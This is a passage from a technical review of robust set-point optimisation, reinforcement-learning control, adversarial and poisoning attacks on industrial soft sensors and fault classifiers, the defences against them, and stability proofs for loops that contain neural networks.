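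### Set-points chosen for the worst case

Even a perfect model can lead to a bad set-point, because controllers never hold a plant exactly where the optimiser wants it. Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz (2023), in *ARRTOC*, choose set-points that remain good when the plant strays. ARRTOC stands for adversarially robust real-time optimization and control, and it solves

min over x of [ max over Δx in U of f(x + Δx) ], subject to h_j(x + Δx) ≤ 0 for every Δx in U.

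Here x is the set-point, f is the cost, each h_j is a limit, and Δx is the plant's deviation from the set-point. U is the set of deviations to guard against, those satisfying Σ(Δx_i/Γ_i)² ≤ 1, where Γ_i is the largest expected deviation of variable i. Engineers find the Γ_i by simulating the controllers under disturbances. The algorithm searches around a candidate set-point for the deviations that give the highest f and for any that break a limit, then moves the set-point away from them. It repeats this until no move helps. The search starts from several points but is not guaranteed to find the worst deviation.

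The first of three simulated examples is a profit surface with a high, narrow peak and a lower, broad one. Profit at the narrow peak is 20.93, but it averaged only 12.40 when the plant deviated from the peak by up to 0.3 units. Profit at the broad peak is 17.90, and it averaged 16.09 under the same deviations. When Ahmed and colleagues reduced the expected deviation to 0.1 units, the algorithm chose the narrow peak, so a controller that keeps the plant closer to its set-point can justify operating at a higher, narrower peak.

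The second example is a bioreactor, in which microbes grow on a feed that flows through continuously. If the feed flows too fast, it washes the microbes out and production stops. This happened in all ten simulated runs at the ordinary optimum, a biomass set-point of 9.0 kg/m³. It happened in none of the runs at ARRTOC's set-point of 8.5 or at a rule-of-thumb set-point of 8.0, and ARRTOC's set-point produced 10% more than the rule of thumb.

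The paper attributes the failures to the optimum being close to the wash-out flow, but its equations point to another cause. At the average feed concentration, the 8.5 set-point needs a slightly faster flow than 9.0 does (0.469 against 0.455 per hour), which is closer to the wash-out limit of 0.495. The steady biomass cannot exceed half the feed concentration, which averaged 20 kg/m³ with a standard deviation of 2. When the feed falls below 18, no flow can maintain a biomass of 9.0, and a controller with integral action keeps moving the flow in one direction. ARRTOC found a safer set-point, but its calculation used a single profit curve for the average feed, and that curve changes with the feed.

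The third example is an evaporator with three PI loops, which Ahmed and colleagues tuned in seven ways. The ordinary optimum lay on three limits and had a predicted profit of $89.03 a second. With the weakest tuning, the plant earned $23.01 a second at that optimum and $49.55 at ARRTOC's set-point. The plant was outside its limits 40% to nearly 70% of the time at the ordinary optimum, compared with about 10% at the ARRTOC set-points. Part of the profit gain comes from the scoring, which counted profit as zero whenever the plant was outside a limit.

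For all seven tunings, ARRTOC's set-points were the limits moved inwards by the expected deviations. With the weakest tuning, for example, the limit on product composition was 0.90 and the expected deviation was 0.13, so the set-point was 0.77. The evaporator is therefore good evidence for margins, but an engineer could have found the same set-points by subtraction. The remaining 10% of violations also show that the plant deviated further than allowed by the Γ values, which the researchers had measured at a different operating point.

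Ahmed and colleagues assume in their case studies that the plant model is known. The bioreactor is a partial exception because they fitted a Gaussian process to 20 simulated steady states, but they used only its average prediction, not its error estimate. The method accepts a neural network for f, and would then give some protection against errors narrower than Γ, because a false peak that narrow has poor results close by and the worst-case calculation rejects it. If the network overestimates performance across a region wider than Γ, every deviation from the chosen point looks good, and the algorithm offers no protection.

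### Policies that search during training

A learned policy is optimised before it runs on the plant, so it can't exploit a new model error from one sample to the next. But training favours the actions that earn the most reward in the simulator, including those that work only because the simulator is wrong. If the policy learns such actions, it keeps them until someone retrains it.

The policy also has no explicit limits to check at run time. In MPC, engineers can lower a temperature limit from 150 °C to 145 °C by changing one number. A policy will not adjust to the new limit unless the limit was one of its inputs in training.

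Training usually represents limits as penalties in the reward, so a policy can earn more reward by risking a violation. If running closer to a limit earns 1 unit per batch and the penalty for a violation is 50, running closer increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a violation by less than 2 percentage points. Constrained reinforcement learning handles limits separately from the reward, but Bloor and colleagues point out that it typically satisfies them only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems. For example, a rule that permits an average of 0.1 violations per batch allows one batch in ten to exceed the limit.

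Some work in their survey keeps an explicit model alongside the policy. Zhang and Li, for example, used the learning agent to update the model parameters in an MPC program as conditions such as catalyst activity changed. The MPC program still chose the actions and could check them against its limits. Petsagkourakis and colleagues instead trained a policy for a bioprocess on an approximate model, then continued training on the true dynamics, where it outperformed nonlinear MPC. The second stage corrects errors learnt from the approximate model, but on a real plant the policy would learn from production batches.

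Brandner and Lucia let the policy adjust only the settings of a conventional recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor. The recipe divides each batch into three phases with 14 adjustable numbers, such as how fast to increase the feed, which temperature to hold and how strongly the temperature controller should react. The policy sets these numbers using the reactor's current state, and ordinary PI controllers regulate the temperature between its decisions.

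For comparison, the researchers trained 288 policies that controlled the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed per batch, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The better of the two still broke them in 1.54% of states and took longer per batch than a fixed recipe. The best recipe-tuning policies, one for each of three reward designs, broke no limits in the 50 batches and on average finished more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe. Nonlinear MPC was the fastest, but it had an exact model of the reactor.

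This is strong evidence that the restricted policy is easier to train, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Even with no violations in fifty batches, the true violation rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The policies were also tested on the same simulated reactor they were trained on, so there was no model error for them to exploit. On a real reactor, operators could still read the recipe's temperature and feed rate at the start of a phase and reject a number that looked wrong. They could hardly do this with a network that moved the valves every few seconds.

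## Deliberate perturbation of sensor signals

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's inputs, chosen to cause a large error in its output. The noise, drift and faults in the earlier sections are not chosen to cause harm, so tests with random noise do not show how wrong the output can be under attack. Most studies of these attacks on industrial models have measured only the model's output, without a plant that responds to it. How much the attacks matter is also uncertain, because anyone who can alter a sensor signal may have simpler ways to do damage.

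### Access, knowledge and aim

The harm an attacker can do depends on which signals they can alter, what they know about the model and what they want to achieve. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos assume an attacker who can alter a limited number of sensors, has complete knowledge of the system and its alarms, and wants to push a critical reading as low or as high as possible.

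Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, assume an attacker with narrower access. In their plant, sensors spread over a wide area send readings to a controller in a guarded building. The attacker can falsify readings on their way in, but cannot reach the controller or the network behind it, so the controller and any detection software receive the same false values. They still assume the attacker has full knowledge of the detection software, because state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial control systems. Other studies assume a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

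For learned policies, *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a common definition in which the adversary can change only what the policy observes, by at most ε per reading, and cannot alter the plant or the policy. The paper notes that this also describes sensor errors and noise. A plant that tolerates every perturbation up to ε therefore tolerates every natural sensor error up to ε.

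### Errors that add up

Suppose a soft sensor averages 50 readings, each scaled so that it equals the product property y plus an error. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, they mostly cancel, and the estimate has a standard deviation of σ/√50, or about 0.14σ. If every reading is wrong by σ in the same direction, the estimate is also wrong by σ, about seven times as much.

Running more noise tests hardly helps to find an error as large as σ. If errors are normally distributed, the estimate would be wrong by σ or more in fewer than one test in a trillion, and the largest error in a million tests would typically be about 0.7σ.

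If an estimate is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights w_i, errors of at most ε on each input can move the output by up to ε·Σ|w_i|. Independent errors with standard deviation ε give the output a standard deviation of ε·√(Σw_i²). The ratio of the first number to the second ranges from 1, when one input has all the weight, to √n, when all n weights are equal in size.

Equal weights are nevertheless the best choice for the 50 readings. When y rises by one unit, every reading rises by one unit, so the weights must add up to 1 for the estimate to rise by the same amount. The worst-case error is then at least ε, which equal weights achieve. Weights of 3 and −2 on two thermometers also add up to 1, but their worst-case error is 5ε. If the two thermometers always moved together in the plant's records, this estimate fits the records as well as their average does. Ordinary training data may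 therefore not prevent a model from learning large weights of opposite sign.

For a neural network, the local gradient takes the place of the weights. If g_i is the slope of the output f with respect to input i at the current operating point, then for small changes δ_i

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ g_i·δ_i,

and both formulas hold with g_i instead of w_i. A network that reads the last 32 samples from 52 sensors has 1,664 inputs, so coordinated errors can move its output up to 41 times as far as random ones. The gradient changes from one operating point to another, so a calculation at one point does not cover the others. For larger changes the approximation fails. Researchers then search for damaging inputs by computer, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

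Errors can also add up over time in a closed loop. In the example plant from the soft-sensor section, the worst sequence of errors, each no larger than σ, moves the product by 1.11σ at a gain of K = 10, hardly more than the standard deviation that random errors produce. At K = 18, near the limit of stability, the worst sequence moves the product by 18σ, while random errors produce a standard deviation of 4.1σ. Averaging the 50 readings reduces the standard deviation from random errors to 0.58σ at K = 18 but leaves the worst case at 18σ. Reducing the gain to 10 would cut the worst case by a factor of 16, even if the engineers knew nothing about the attack.

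### Soft sensors and fast copies of simulations

Kong and Ge (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors*, were the first to test adversarial attacks on neural soft sensors. They examined the weaknesses of existing methods and designed two new ones, which they considered more likely to trick technicians into wrong operations. Such attacks can therefore cause harm even when the soft sensor only advises technicians. Chen, Zhu and He (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Neural Network-Based Industrial Soft Sensors*, proposed two further attack methods.

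Kong and Ge's experiments used data from ammonia synthesis, according to *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A false estimate in that process could lead engineers or actuators to cut the feed or lower the reaction temperature unnecessarily. Another 2024 attack, by Guo, Liu and Liu, used a physics-based model of the process and needed no measured values of the product property.

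Guo, Chen and colleagues studied the growth of silicon crystals for semiconductors. Their soft sensor uses eight measurements, such as heater power and crystal diameter, to estimate the ratio of the crystal's pulling speed to the temperature gradient at its growing surface. This ratio affects how many defects form. The researchers perturbed each input by at most 5% of its range.

A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports errors for a soft sensor that estimates how heat deforms the rotor of a power-station air preheater. Small perturbations from four attack methods raised the undefended model's mean absolute error by 8% to 36%, in the worst case from 0.0329 to 0.0446. The increase is modest, though an average can hide large errors at particular moments.

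In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to replace a slow simulation of a heat exchanger for nuclear systems. Each network takes 102 inputs (the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall) and predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. The networks' normal error was 1.3% to 1.5%. Changing a few inputs within their operating bounds raised it to between 37% and 63%, depending on the network, but random changes of the same size almost never caused a large error.

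The paper's summary attributes these figures to changes in fewer than 1% of the inputs, which means a single input. But in its table of success rates, changing one input never pushed any network's error above 40%. Changing three inputs did so for the most vulnerable network in 78% of the samples.

Roy and colleagues explain the differences between networks using the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. One network was sensitive to input changes in almost only one direction, yet it was not the most vulnerable, because it builds its output from a few fixed patterns, which caps the error. The most vulnerable network was sensitive in about four directions and strongly amplified changes in them.

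The training data may be part of the cause. The heat flux always followed half a sine wave, so its 100 values rose and fell together, and the training data never included a change in just one of them. Training therefore left the network's response to such a change undetermined, like the weights of the two thermometers. Training on irregular heat-flux profiles might help, as might software that rejects any profile with a sudden jump between neighbouring points.

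### Fault diagnosis on the Tennessee Eastman process

A fault-diagnosis network's output can determine when operators or software intervene, even though the network does not set valves itself. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) tested three such networks on recorded runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulator with 28 fault types. They applied six kinds of perturbation, including random noise, and capped the change in each reading at values from 0.015 to 0.3 standard deviations.

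Without perturbation, the simplest of the three networks classified the plant's condition correctly in 89% of cases. Random changes of 0.03 standard deviations in every reading reduced this only to 88%, but the five deliberate attacks reduced it to between 49% and 54% with changes of the same size. Random changes had to be ten times as large to reduce accuracy by a similar amount. One of the five attacks used only the network's recorded inputs and outputs and was about as effective as those that used its internal parameters, so keeping the parameters secret would give little protection.

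*One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) shows that an attacker can sometimes mislead a fault classifier by changing only one variable. On Tennessee Eastman data, this attack succeeded almost as often as the best comparable attack on all variables, and on data about faults in steel plates it sometimes succeeded more often. The classifiers must have depended heavily on individual variables, so a single failed instrument could cause a wrong diagnosis even without an attacker.

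### When the plant responds

In the tests on soft sensors, heat-exchanger networks and fault classifiers, no controller acted on the false output.

*Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems* (Ye and Tang, 2025) analyses attacks on a linear plant model with feedback control. An observer, software that estimates the plant's full state from its measurements, supplies that estimate to the controller, so false data distort first the estimate, then the control action, and then the plant itself. Ye and Tang calculate the attacker's best trade-off between disturbing the plant and avoiding noticeable changes in the measurements. They quantify both the disturbance and the change in the measurements by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

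The calculation also ranks measurements and whole process units by how much disruption an attacker could cause through them and at what risk of detection. Ye and Tang demonstrate this on a two-reactor process. A plant owner could use the ranking to decide which sensors to protect first. But the model holds only near a steady state and contains no neural network, so the ranking may change during start-up or with a learned soft sensor in the loop.

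Kravchik and colleagues studied poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. They targeted a neural network that detects abnormal readings and is retrained on recent plant data. They showed that false readings during normal operation can train such a detector to accept a later attack. A soft sensor that retrains automatically has the same weakness, as the example of the drifting analyser showed.

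Kravchik and colleagues tested the poisoning attack on artificial data, on records from a testbed and in a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process. The simulation is the most informative test because, unlike recorded data, it responds to the attack. If a false reading understates the level in a tank, the controller closes the outlet, the true level rises, and other instruments may register the change. They report that these responses made poisoning harder. Tests on recorded data may therefore overstate the danger of slow attacks, though the same feedback can amplify an error when the loop is badly tuned.

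### Whether an attacker could do worse directly

A common objection is that such attacks are needlessly elaborate, since anyone who can alter sensor signals could cause more damage by simpler means. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves point out that without any checks, an attacker who controls a critical sensor can cause a major failure directly. If the attacker makes a reactor's temperature reading falsely low, the controller will heat the reactor, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about a neural network.

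The objection is right for an attacker with that kind of access, but it is weaker if the attacker can reach only some of the signals. If the purity analyser is well protected but the thermometers around the column are not, a soft sensor that estimates purity from the thermometers gives the attacker a new way to influence the purity loop. How much they can do depends on the model's weights. To move an average of 50 readings by σ through only five of them, they would have to change each by 10σ, which simple range checks might catch. If the model depends mainly on one thermometer, a much smaller change is enough.

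A crude false reading may set off an alarm within minutes, so an attacker who wants to waste steam or spoil product for months has a reason to keep changes to the signal small. But small changes limit the physical damage. Kravchik and colleagues note that it is difficult to affect a process significantly while avoiding a neural detector. Subtle attacks therefore seem a greater threat to profit and quality than to safety, unless the plant already runs close to a dangerous limit.

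Sending direct commands does not always give an attacker more power than deceiving the model. In the column-level example, engineers limited the model to a 10% change in outflow. If the controller enforces that limit on every command, an attacker who sends false commands through it can do no more than one who deceives the model. An attacker who can change the limit does not need to deceive the model. An interlock with its own instrument can stop either attack, provided that instrument reads correctly. The later section on process safety practice covers attacks on the safety system.

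The best reason to study the worst case is that natural errors, without any attacker, can also push many readings in the same direction. A cold night, a shared power supply or one bad batch of calibration gas may shift many instruments together. If the errors in the 50 readings have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the standard deviation of the average rises from 0.14σ to 0.34σ. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.71σ, five times the figure from a test with independent noise. The harm depends on the model, since weights of opposite signs may cancel a shared error. Engineers can test this by adding the same error to all the instruments that a common cause would affect and watching the model's output.

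### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed examples as well as ordinary ones. It minimises

L = l(f(x), y) + λ·l(f(x′), y),

where l is the error on one example, x′ is a perturbed version of x with the same correct answer y, and λ sets how much the perturbed examples count. The perturbed examples have to be close to the worst ones available, or the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

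Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks more robust to attacks but less accurate on normal data. One of their networks, trained on a wide range of perturbation sizes, kept an accuracy of at least 72% under every attack they tried. However, its accuracy on normal data fell from 90% to 77%, which more than doubled its error rate. The unprotected network was right 47% of the time under their iterative gradient attack with changes of 0.03 standard deviations, so adversarial training would raise average accuracy only if more than about 30% of the data were under such an attack. An owner might still accept the lower accuracy on normal data, because an attacker can choose the moment when a wrong diagnosis does the most harm.

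When trained against one basic attack at a single size, 0.1 standard deviations, the network kept its 90% accuracy on normal data but remained vulnerable to changes of 0.05 or 0.2. Zhuo and colleagues report that training against their one-variable attack even improved their classifiers' accuracy. Any loss of accuracy appears to depend on how many different attacks the network has to resist.

The benchmark also compared four other defences and a combination of two methods. Its results show that noise tests can be misleading. Gradient regularisation, which penalises steep slopes during training, raised the simplest network's accuracy from 50% to 72% under random changes of 0.3 standard deviations, but lowered it from 24% to 18% under the strongest deliberate attack of the same size.

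Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first, kept accuracy at 88% under two attacks that use the network's gradient. It gave no protection against an attack that used only inputs and outputs, because it had made the gradient harder to use without making the network less sensitive to perturbations.

*AADMIP* (2024), from the same researchers, is a software tool for such comparisons. In its demonstration, rounding each reading to a coarse grid was the best defence at almost every perturbation size, and adversarial training was better only near 0.1. However, the demonstration used only one attack method. In the benchmark, the simplest network with rounded inputs kept 82% accuracy under that method at a size of 0.3 but only 19% under another. Combining rounding with adversarial training gave a better compromise. One network with both defences kept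 89% accuracy on normal data and at least 70% under every attack of size 0.03, although its accuracy fell to 42% under one attack of size 0.3.

Soft sensors face the same conflict between accuracy and robustness. Guo, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce it by training the network to use features that look the same in normal and perturbed data, and reported that this balanced the two "to some extent". The 2026 method by Guo and colleagues trains only on small perturbations and uses a detector to handle larger ones. It cut the preheater model's error under small perturbations from 0.038–0.045 to 0.014–0.028 and hardly changed its error on normal data.

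Under all four attacks, the retrained model was more accurate on the perturbed data than on normal data, where its error was between 0.033 and 0.039. This is odd because the attacks were meant to cause errors. The two test sets may have differed in difficulty, or the perturbations may have contained clues to the correct answer that the network had learned to use. If the network relied on such clues, the defence might fail against a new attack that does not contain them.

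Adversarial training can also make a control loop worse at correcting lasting disturbances. If the 50-reading estimate follows real changes correctly, its worst case cannot be below ε. Training that lowers the worst case to 0.7ε must reduce the sum of the weights to 0.7 or less, so the soft sensor shows a real change of 1 point as at most 0.7. On the worked plant with K = 10, a sum of 0.7 raises the share of a lasting disturbance left in the product from 9% to 12.5%. This may be an acceptable trade-off, but revealing it takes a test such as the set-point step test for soft sensors, because prediction scores alone do not show it.

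### Checks between sensors

Instead of making the model less sensitive, engineers can check whether its inputs agree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues predict each sensor's reading from all the others and raise an alarm if

|f_s(other readings) − y_s| > τ_s,

where y_s is the reading of sensor s, f_s is the model that predicts it and τ_s is the alarm threshold. If the other readings are honest, an attacker can shift this one without an alarm by at most τ_s plus the model's own prediction error. The check does not prevent the attack, but it puts a limit on it.

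The acceptable rate of false alarms determines how tight that limit can be. Suppose software checks all 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman process once a minute, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed. Each threshold then has to be about five standard deviations of the prediction error to keep false alarms to about one a month. An undetected bias of that size could still matter, because integral action passes the full bias to the product.

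Ghafouri and colleagues lower the detection thresholds for sensors through which an attack would do the most harm and raise them for those where it would do the least, so that the total number of false alarms stays about the same. In their Tennessee Eastman case study, this significantly reduced the impact of attacks. However, they define impact as the shift in the critical reading, not the resulting change in the plant.

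Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence if one attacker can reach them all. Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors usually share a location and protection, and often a supplier, so they guard against faults better than against targeted attacks. A laboratory sample that travels by a different route is a better check, although it is slow.

*SRLR* (2025) describes software that expresses the relationship between sensors and actuators as explicit formulas that operators can read. A false reading doesn't fit the formula, which reveals the attack. The software outperformed several neural detectors in the paper's tests. However, most of the test attacks changed control logic or outputs, or pushed readings outside their valid range, and small coordinated changes are harder to detect than these.

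The detector in the 2026 preheater study recognised larger perturbations with at least 98.42% accuracy. Its usefulness in a plant also depends on how often it flags normal readings. If the published accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same test data, they imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.3% to 1.4% of normal samples. At one estimate a minute, that would be roughly 5 to 20 false alarms a day. Operators would soon ignore them, and switching to manual control each time would itself disturb the plant.

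Several studies found that carefully chosen changes to sensor signals can evade common detection methods, so readings may have been altered even if no alarm is raised.

### Policies trained against sensor errors

Engineers can also train a policy together with an adversary, a second network rewarded for making the policy perform badly. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that this training often becomes unstable because an unrestricted adversary produces disturbances so large that they dominate the learning. The paper proposes training the policy on the ratio of its cost to the size of the disturbance, which resembles the ratio of plant deviation to disturbance in H-infinity control.

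*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) limits the adversary to errors that sensors might plausibly have. It simulates two turbines in a line, with a policy that turns them slightly away from the wind so that the slower air behind the first partly misses the second. The simulation runs in closed loop because the policy's actions change the wind that reaches the second turbine, although the system is not a chemical process.

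The adversary could shift the wind speed reading by up to 4 m/s, wind direction by 10°, turbine angle by 20° and power by 0.5 MW. Each error started at zero and could change by at most a tenth of its limit every ten seconds. For comparison, Quick and colleagues trained another policy with random noise and constant random biases within the same limits.

In the worst case tested, the policy trained on random errors produced 39% less power than turbines that simply face the wind. The false readings led it to command angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine. The best policy trained against adversaries still produced 7.9% more power than the turbines that face the wind. Both policies were subject to the same bias limits, so this is good evidence that training with random errors can leave a controller unprepared for coordinated ones.

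The 7.9% is not a guaranteed minimum. Quick and colleagues chose the policy because it did best against a group of adversaries, then tested it against the strongest of them. They report that adversaries trained this way consistently beat the policy they were trained against, so a new adversary trained against the final policy might do much more damage. After several rounds of training, some policies could no longer operate properly with unaltered sensor signals. The researchers also expect results to vary with the random starting point.

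The error limits are also wide. The simulated wind blew at 6 to 7 m/s, so an error of 4 m/s is more than half the true value. For a chemical plant, engineers could use calibration records to set tighter limits and could include faults that several instruments share.

Quick and colleagues also tested a conventional controller that calculates the turbine angles from a wake model. They designed it so that false readings could make it choose useless angles but could not turn the turbines far from the true wind direction. Several adversaries removed almost all of its gain, but its output stayed close to that of turbines facing the wind. This protection requires each turbine to have an accurate wind direction signal that the attacker cannot change.

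## Stability proofs, run-time checks and fallbacks

Unlike a search for damaging inputs, a stability proof can cover every case, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the loop. The plant will sometimes differ from that model, so engineers also check a learned model while it runs. If a check rejects the learned model, conventional or manual control takes over as a fallback.

### What a stability proof claims

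A loop is asymptotically stable if every deviation from its resting point dies out. Engineers usually prove this with a Lyapunov function, a formula V that turns the loop's state into a single number. V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every sample from every state except the resting point, the loop must approach that point, so engineers can prove stability without calculating the individual paths the loop could take.

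The worked plant from the earlier sections, y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k), needs only V = y². With the controller u(k) = −10·ŷ(k), where ŷ is the soft sensor's estimate, the loop is

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) − ŷ(k).

A perfect soft sensor leaves −0.1·y(k), so V falls to 1% of its value at each sample.

Now let the soft sensor be a network with a single unit, ŷ = 2·tanh(0.9·y). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. Its output always lies between zero and its input, so tanh(q) equals q multiplied by some factor δ between 0 and 1. This is a sector bound, because the curve stays in the sector between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1. The estimate is then 1.8·δ·y, and the loop becomes

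y(k+1) = (0.9 − 1.8δ)·y(k).

The factor in brackets lies between −0.9 and 0.9 for every possible δ, so V falls by at least 19% at each sample, from any starting point.

The argument applies to any sensor whose estimate lies between 0 and 1.8y, not only to one shaped like tanh. This range excludes the sine-shaped sensor with small errors and the wrong slope, but it includes a dead sensor that always returns zero, because this plant settles even without control. A sensor with a constant bias b also gives a stable loop, which settles 0.91b below the target. Stability therefore means that deviations die out, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop corrects disturbances well or settles at the target.

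### A recurrent soft sensor on a boiler

Hilgert and Schwung apply this method to a loop with a recurrent soft sensor, where the state includes the network's memory as well as the plant and controller states. Their V has a quadratic part, like y², and a term for each nonlinear unit based on the area under the unit's curve from zero to its present input. The proof also uses the fact that the slope of tanh stays between 0 and 1. These additions let the test prove stability for some loops where a purely quadratic V would fail.

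The method doesn't apply to the standard recurrent networks, the GRU and the LSTM. These have gates, signals between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals to control how much of its memory the network keeps. If a unit's output is h·z, where h is a stored value and z is a gate, the integral of that output as h rises from 0 to 1 depends on when the gate opens. The integral is 0.5 if the gate opens fully before h rises and 0 if it opens afterwards. Both paths end at the same h and z, so the integral is not a function of the state and can't form part of V. This rules out one kind of Lyapunov function for gated networks, but it doesn't show that loops containing them are unstable.

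Hilgert and Schwung therefore modified the GRU. Its memory follows

h(k) = (1 − s)·c(k) + s·h(k−1),

where c is the newly calculated content and s is a set of proportions that stay fixed after training. In a GRU, a gate recalculates these proportions at every sample. The modified network keeps a second gate, but adds its signal instead of multiplying by it. Each nonlinear unit then depends on a single number, as the method requires.

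The modification makes the network somewhat less flexible, because it can't hold its memory longer in some conditions than in others. On NASA data about the remaining life of jet engines, the modified network had a typical error of 20.65, compared with 19.41 for the GRU and 21.24 for the LSTM, averaged over all the settings tried for each network. These averages show that the modified network is about as easy to train as the other two, but they don't compare the best versions of each.

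Proving that V always falls requires finding suitable weights for its terms. These weights must satisfy a linear matrix inequality, vᵀGv < 0 for every non-zero vector v, where the matrix G is built from the loop's equations and the weights. If standard optimisation software finds such weights, the loop is stable from every starting point. If it finds none, the loop may or may not be stable. The matrix problem grows with the square of the number of hidden units, so large networks may be too large to check this way.

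The software found a solution for the linear boiler model and its small network, and the paper concludes that the loop is globally asymptotically stable "within the numerical tolerances of the solver".

The inequalities cover every function in the sector from 0 to 1, including functions that are almost zero. The method treats the valve limits as another such function, so it has to cover a controller whose commands hardly reach the valves. As the commands reaching the valves approach zero, the PI controller's stored sum of past errors no longer dies away, and neither does one of the boiler's own states. With the published matrices, the strict inequalities therefore can't have an exact solution, and the software can only have found an approximate one. This is no evidence that the loop is unstable, and it did settle in simulation. But an exact proof for a loop with integral action needs a narrower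 claim, for example that at least a tenth of each command reaches the valve, which holds only within a limited operating region.

### Input-to-state stability and reachability

Real loops never come to rest completely, because noise and disturbances keep arriving. Input-to-state stability covers this case. In the form given by *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025), it requires

‖s(t)‖ ≤ β(‖s(0)‖, t) + γ(largest input so far),

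where s is the state, β is an effect of the starting state that shrinks to zero over time, and γ is a bound that grows with the size of the inputs. For the worked loop with a perfect sensor and disturbances of at most w per sample, this becomes |y(k)| ≤ 0.1ᵏ·|y(0)| + 1.11w. The proof therefore gives a size for the deviation that remains.

*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* gives a stability condition that engineers can check from an LSTM's weights, so it applies to standard gated networks, unlike Hilgert and Schwung's method. In *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025) derive a condition that involves fewer of the weights, and add a training penalty that encourages the network to meet it. On data from a thermal system, the resulting LSTM was more accurate than both a physics-based model and an LSTM trained without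 the penalty.

These conditions concern the network alone. Engineers can extend the result to the loop with the small-gain test, which requires the product of all the parts' gains to be less than 1. The worked plant has a gain of 1, so with a perfect sensor only controllers with K below 1 pass, although the loop is stable for K up to 19. Relying on the test would therefore leave more than half of every lasting disturbance uncorrected. Hilgert and Schwung criticise input-to-state conditions for being too conservative in the same way.

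Reachability analysis calculates every state the loop could reach from a given set of starting points. Suppose y starts anywhere between −1 and 1, with K = 10 and sensor errors and disturbances of at most 0.05 each. Then y lies within 0.2 of the target after one sample, within 0.12 after two, and within 0.111 in the long run. Engineers can compare these ranges directly with a temperature or pressure limit.

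Checking a grid of states becomes harder as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, note that graphics processors don't remove this exponential growth. Engineers can reduce the work by enclosing the reachable states in a simple shape such as a box. However, the box also contains states the plant can't reach, and this excess can grow with each step.

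### When a premise of the proof fails

All these proofs assume a correct plant model. If maintenance staff fit a larger valve that doubles the effect of each movement, the pole in the worked example changes from −0.1 to 0.9 − 0.2·10 = −1.1, and the loop becomes unstable even with a perfect sensor. Engineers can prepare for such changes by proving stability for a range of plants, such as every valve effect between 0.05 and 0.15, but that proof would not cover the larger valve's effect of 0.2.

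A proof may also hold only within a stated operating region. If engineers measured a network's sector bound on records with y between −1 and 1, they don't know the bound outside that range. A large upset can push the plant out of the region, and the proof then doesn't show whether the plant will return.

If the measurements are wrong, the loop may remain stable, as proved, but hold the product at the wrong value. A stuck reading removes the feedback.

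The last premise of the stability proof is that the network does not change. Retraining changes the weights, even if only slightly, so engineers have to repeat the proof before the controller uses the new weights. A plant that retrains its soft sensor every night would need software that repeats the proof automatically and keeps the old network if the proof fails.

### Checks on the inputs

Run-time checking starts with input validation, which applies simple rules to each signal before it reaches the learned model. A reading must lie within its possible range, must not change faster than the process can, and must not stay exactly constant for longer than its normal noise allows. These rules catch broken wires, spikes and stuck instruments.

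Checks on a reading's range and rate of change miss values that are plausible but wrong. At Texas City, the level transmitter's reading stayed within its range and changed slowly while the tower overfilled. Deliberate changes to readings can also pass these checks. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) restricted their test inputs to physically possible values for a fuel cell and still found small changes that misled a neural predictor of its condition (*Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*).

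If the software replaces a rejected reading with the last good value and the controller keeps integrating, the substitute acts like a stuck sensor. The software should therefore stop the integral action when it substitutes a value, and hand over to the fallback if the reading doesn't recover soon.

The next check asks whether the readings are familiar in combination. One common test calculates the Mahalanobis distance d from the training data,

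d² = (x − m)ᵀ·S⁻¹·(x − m),

where x is the set of readings, m is their average in the training data, and S describes their spread and correlation. (The same distance can serve as a trust region inside an optimiser.) Take two thermometers whose readings have a correlation of 0.99. If both read one standard deviation high, d² is about 1. If one reads high and the other low by the same amount, d² is 200, although each reading would pass a range check.

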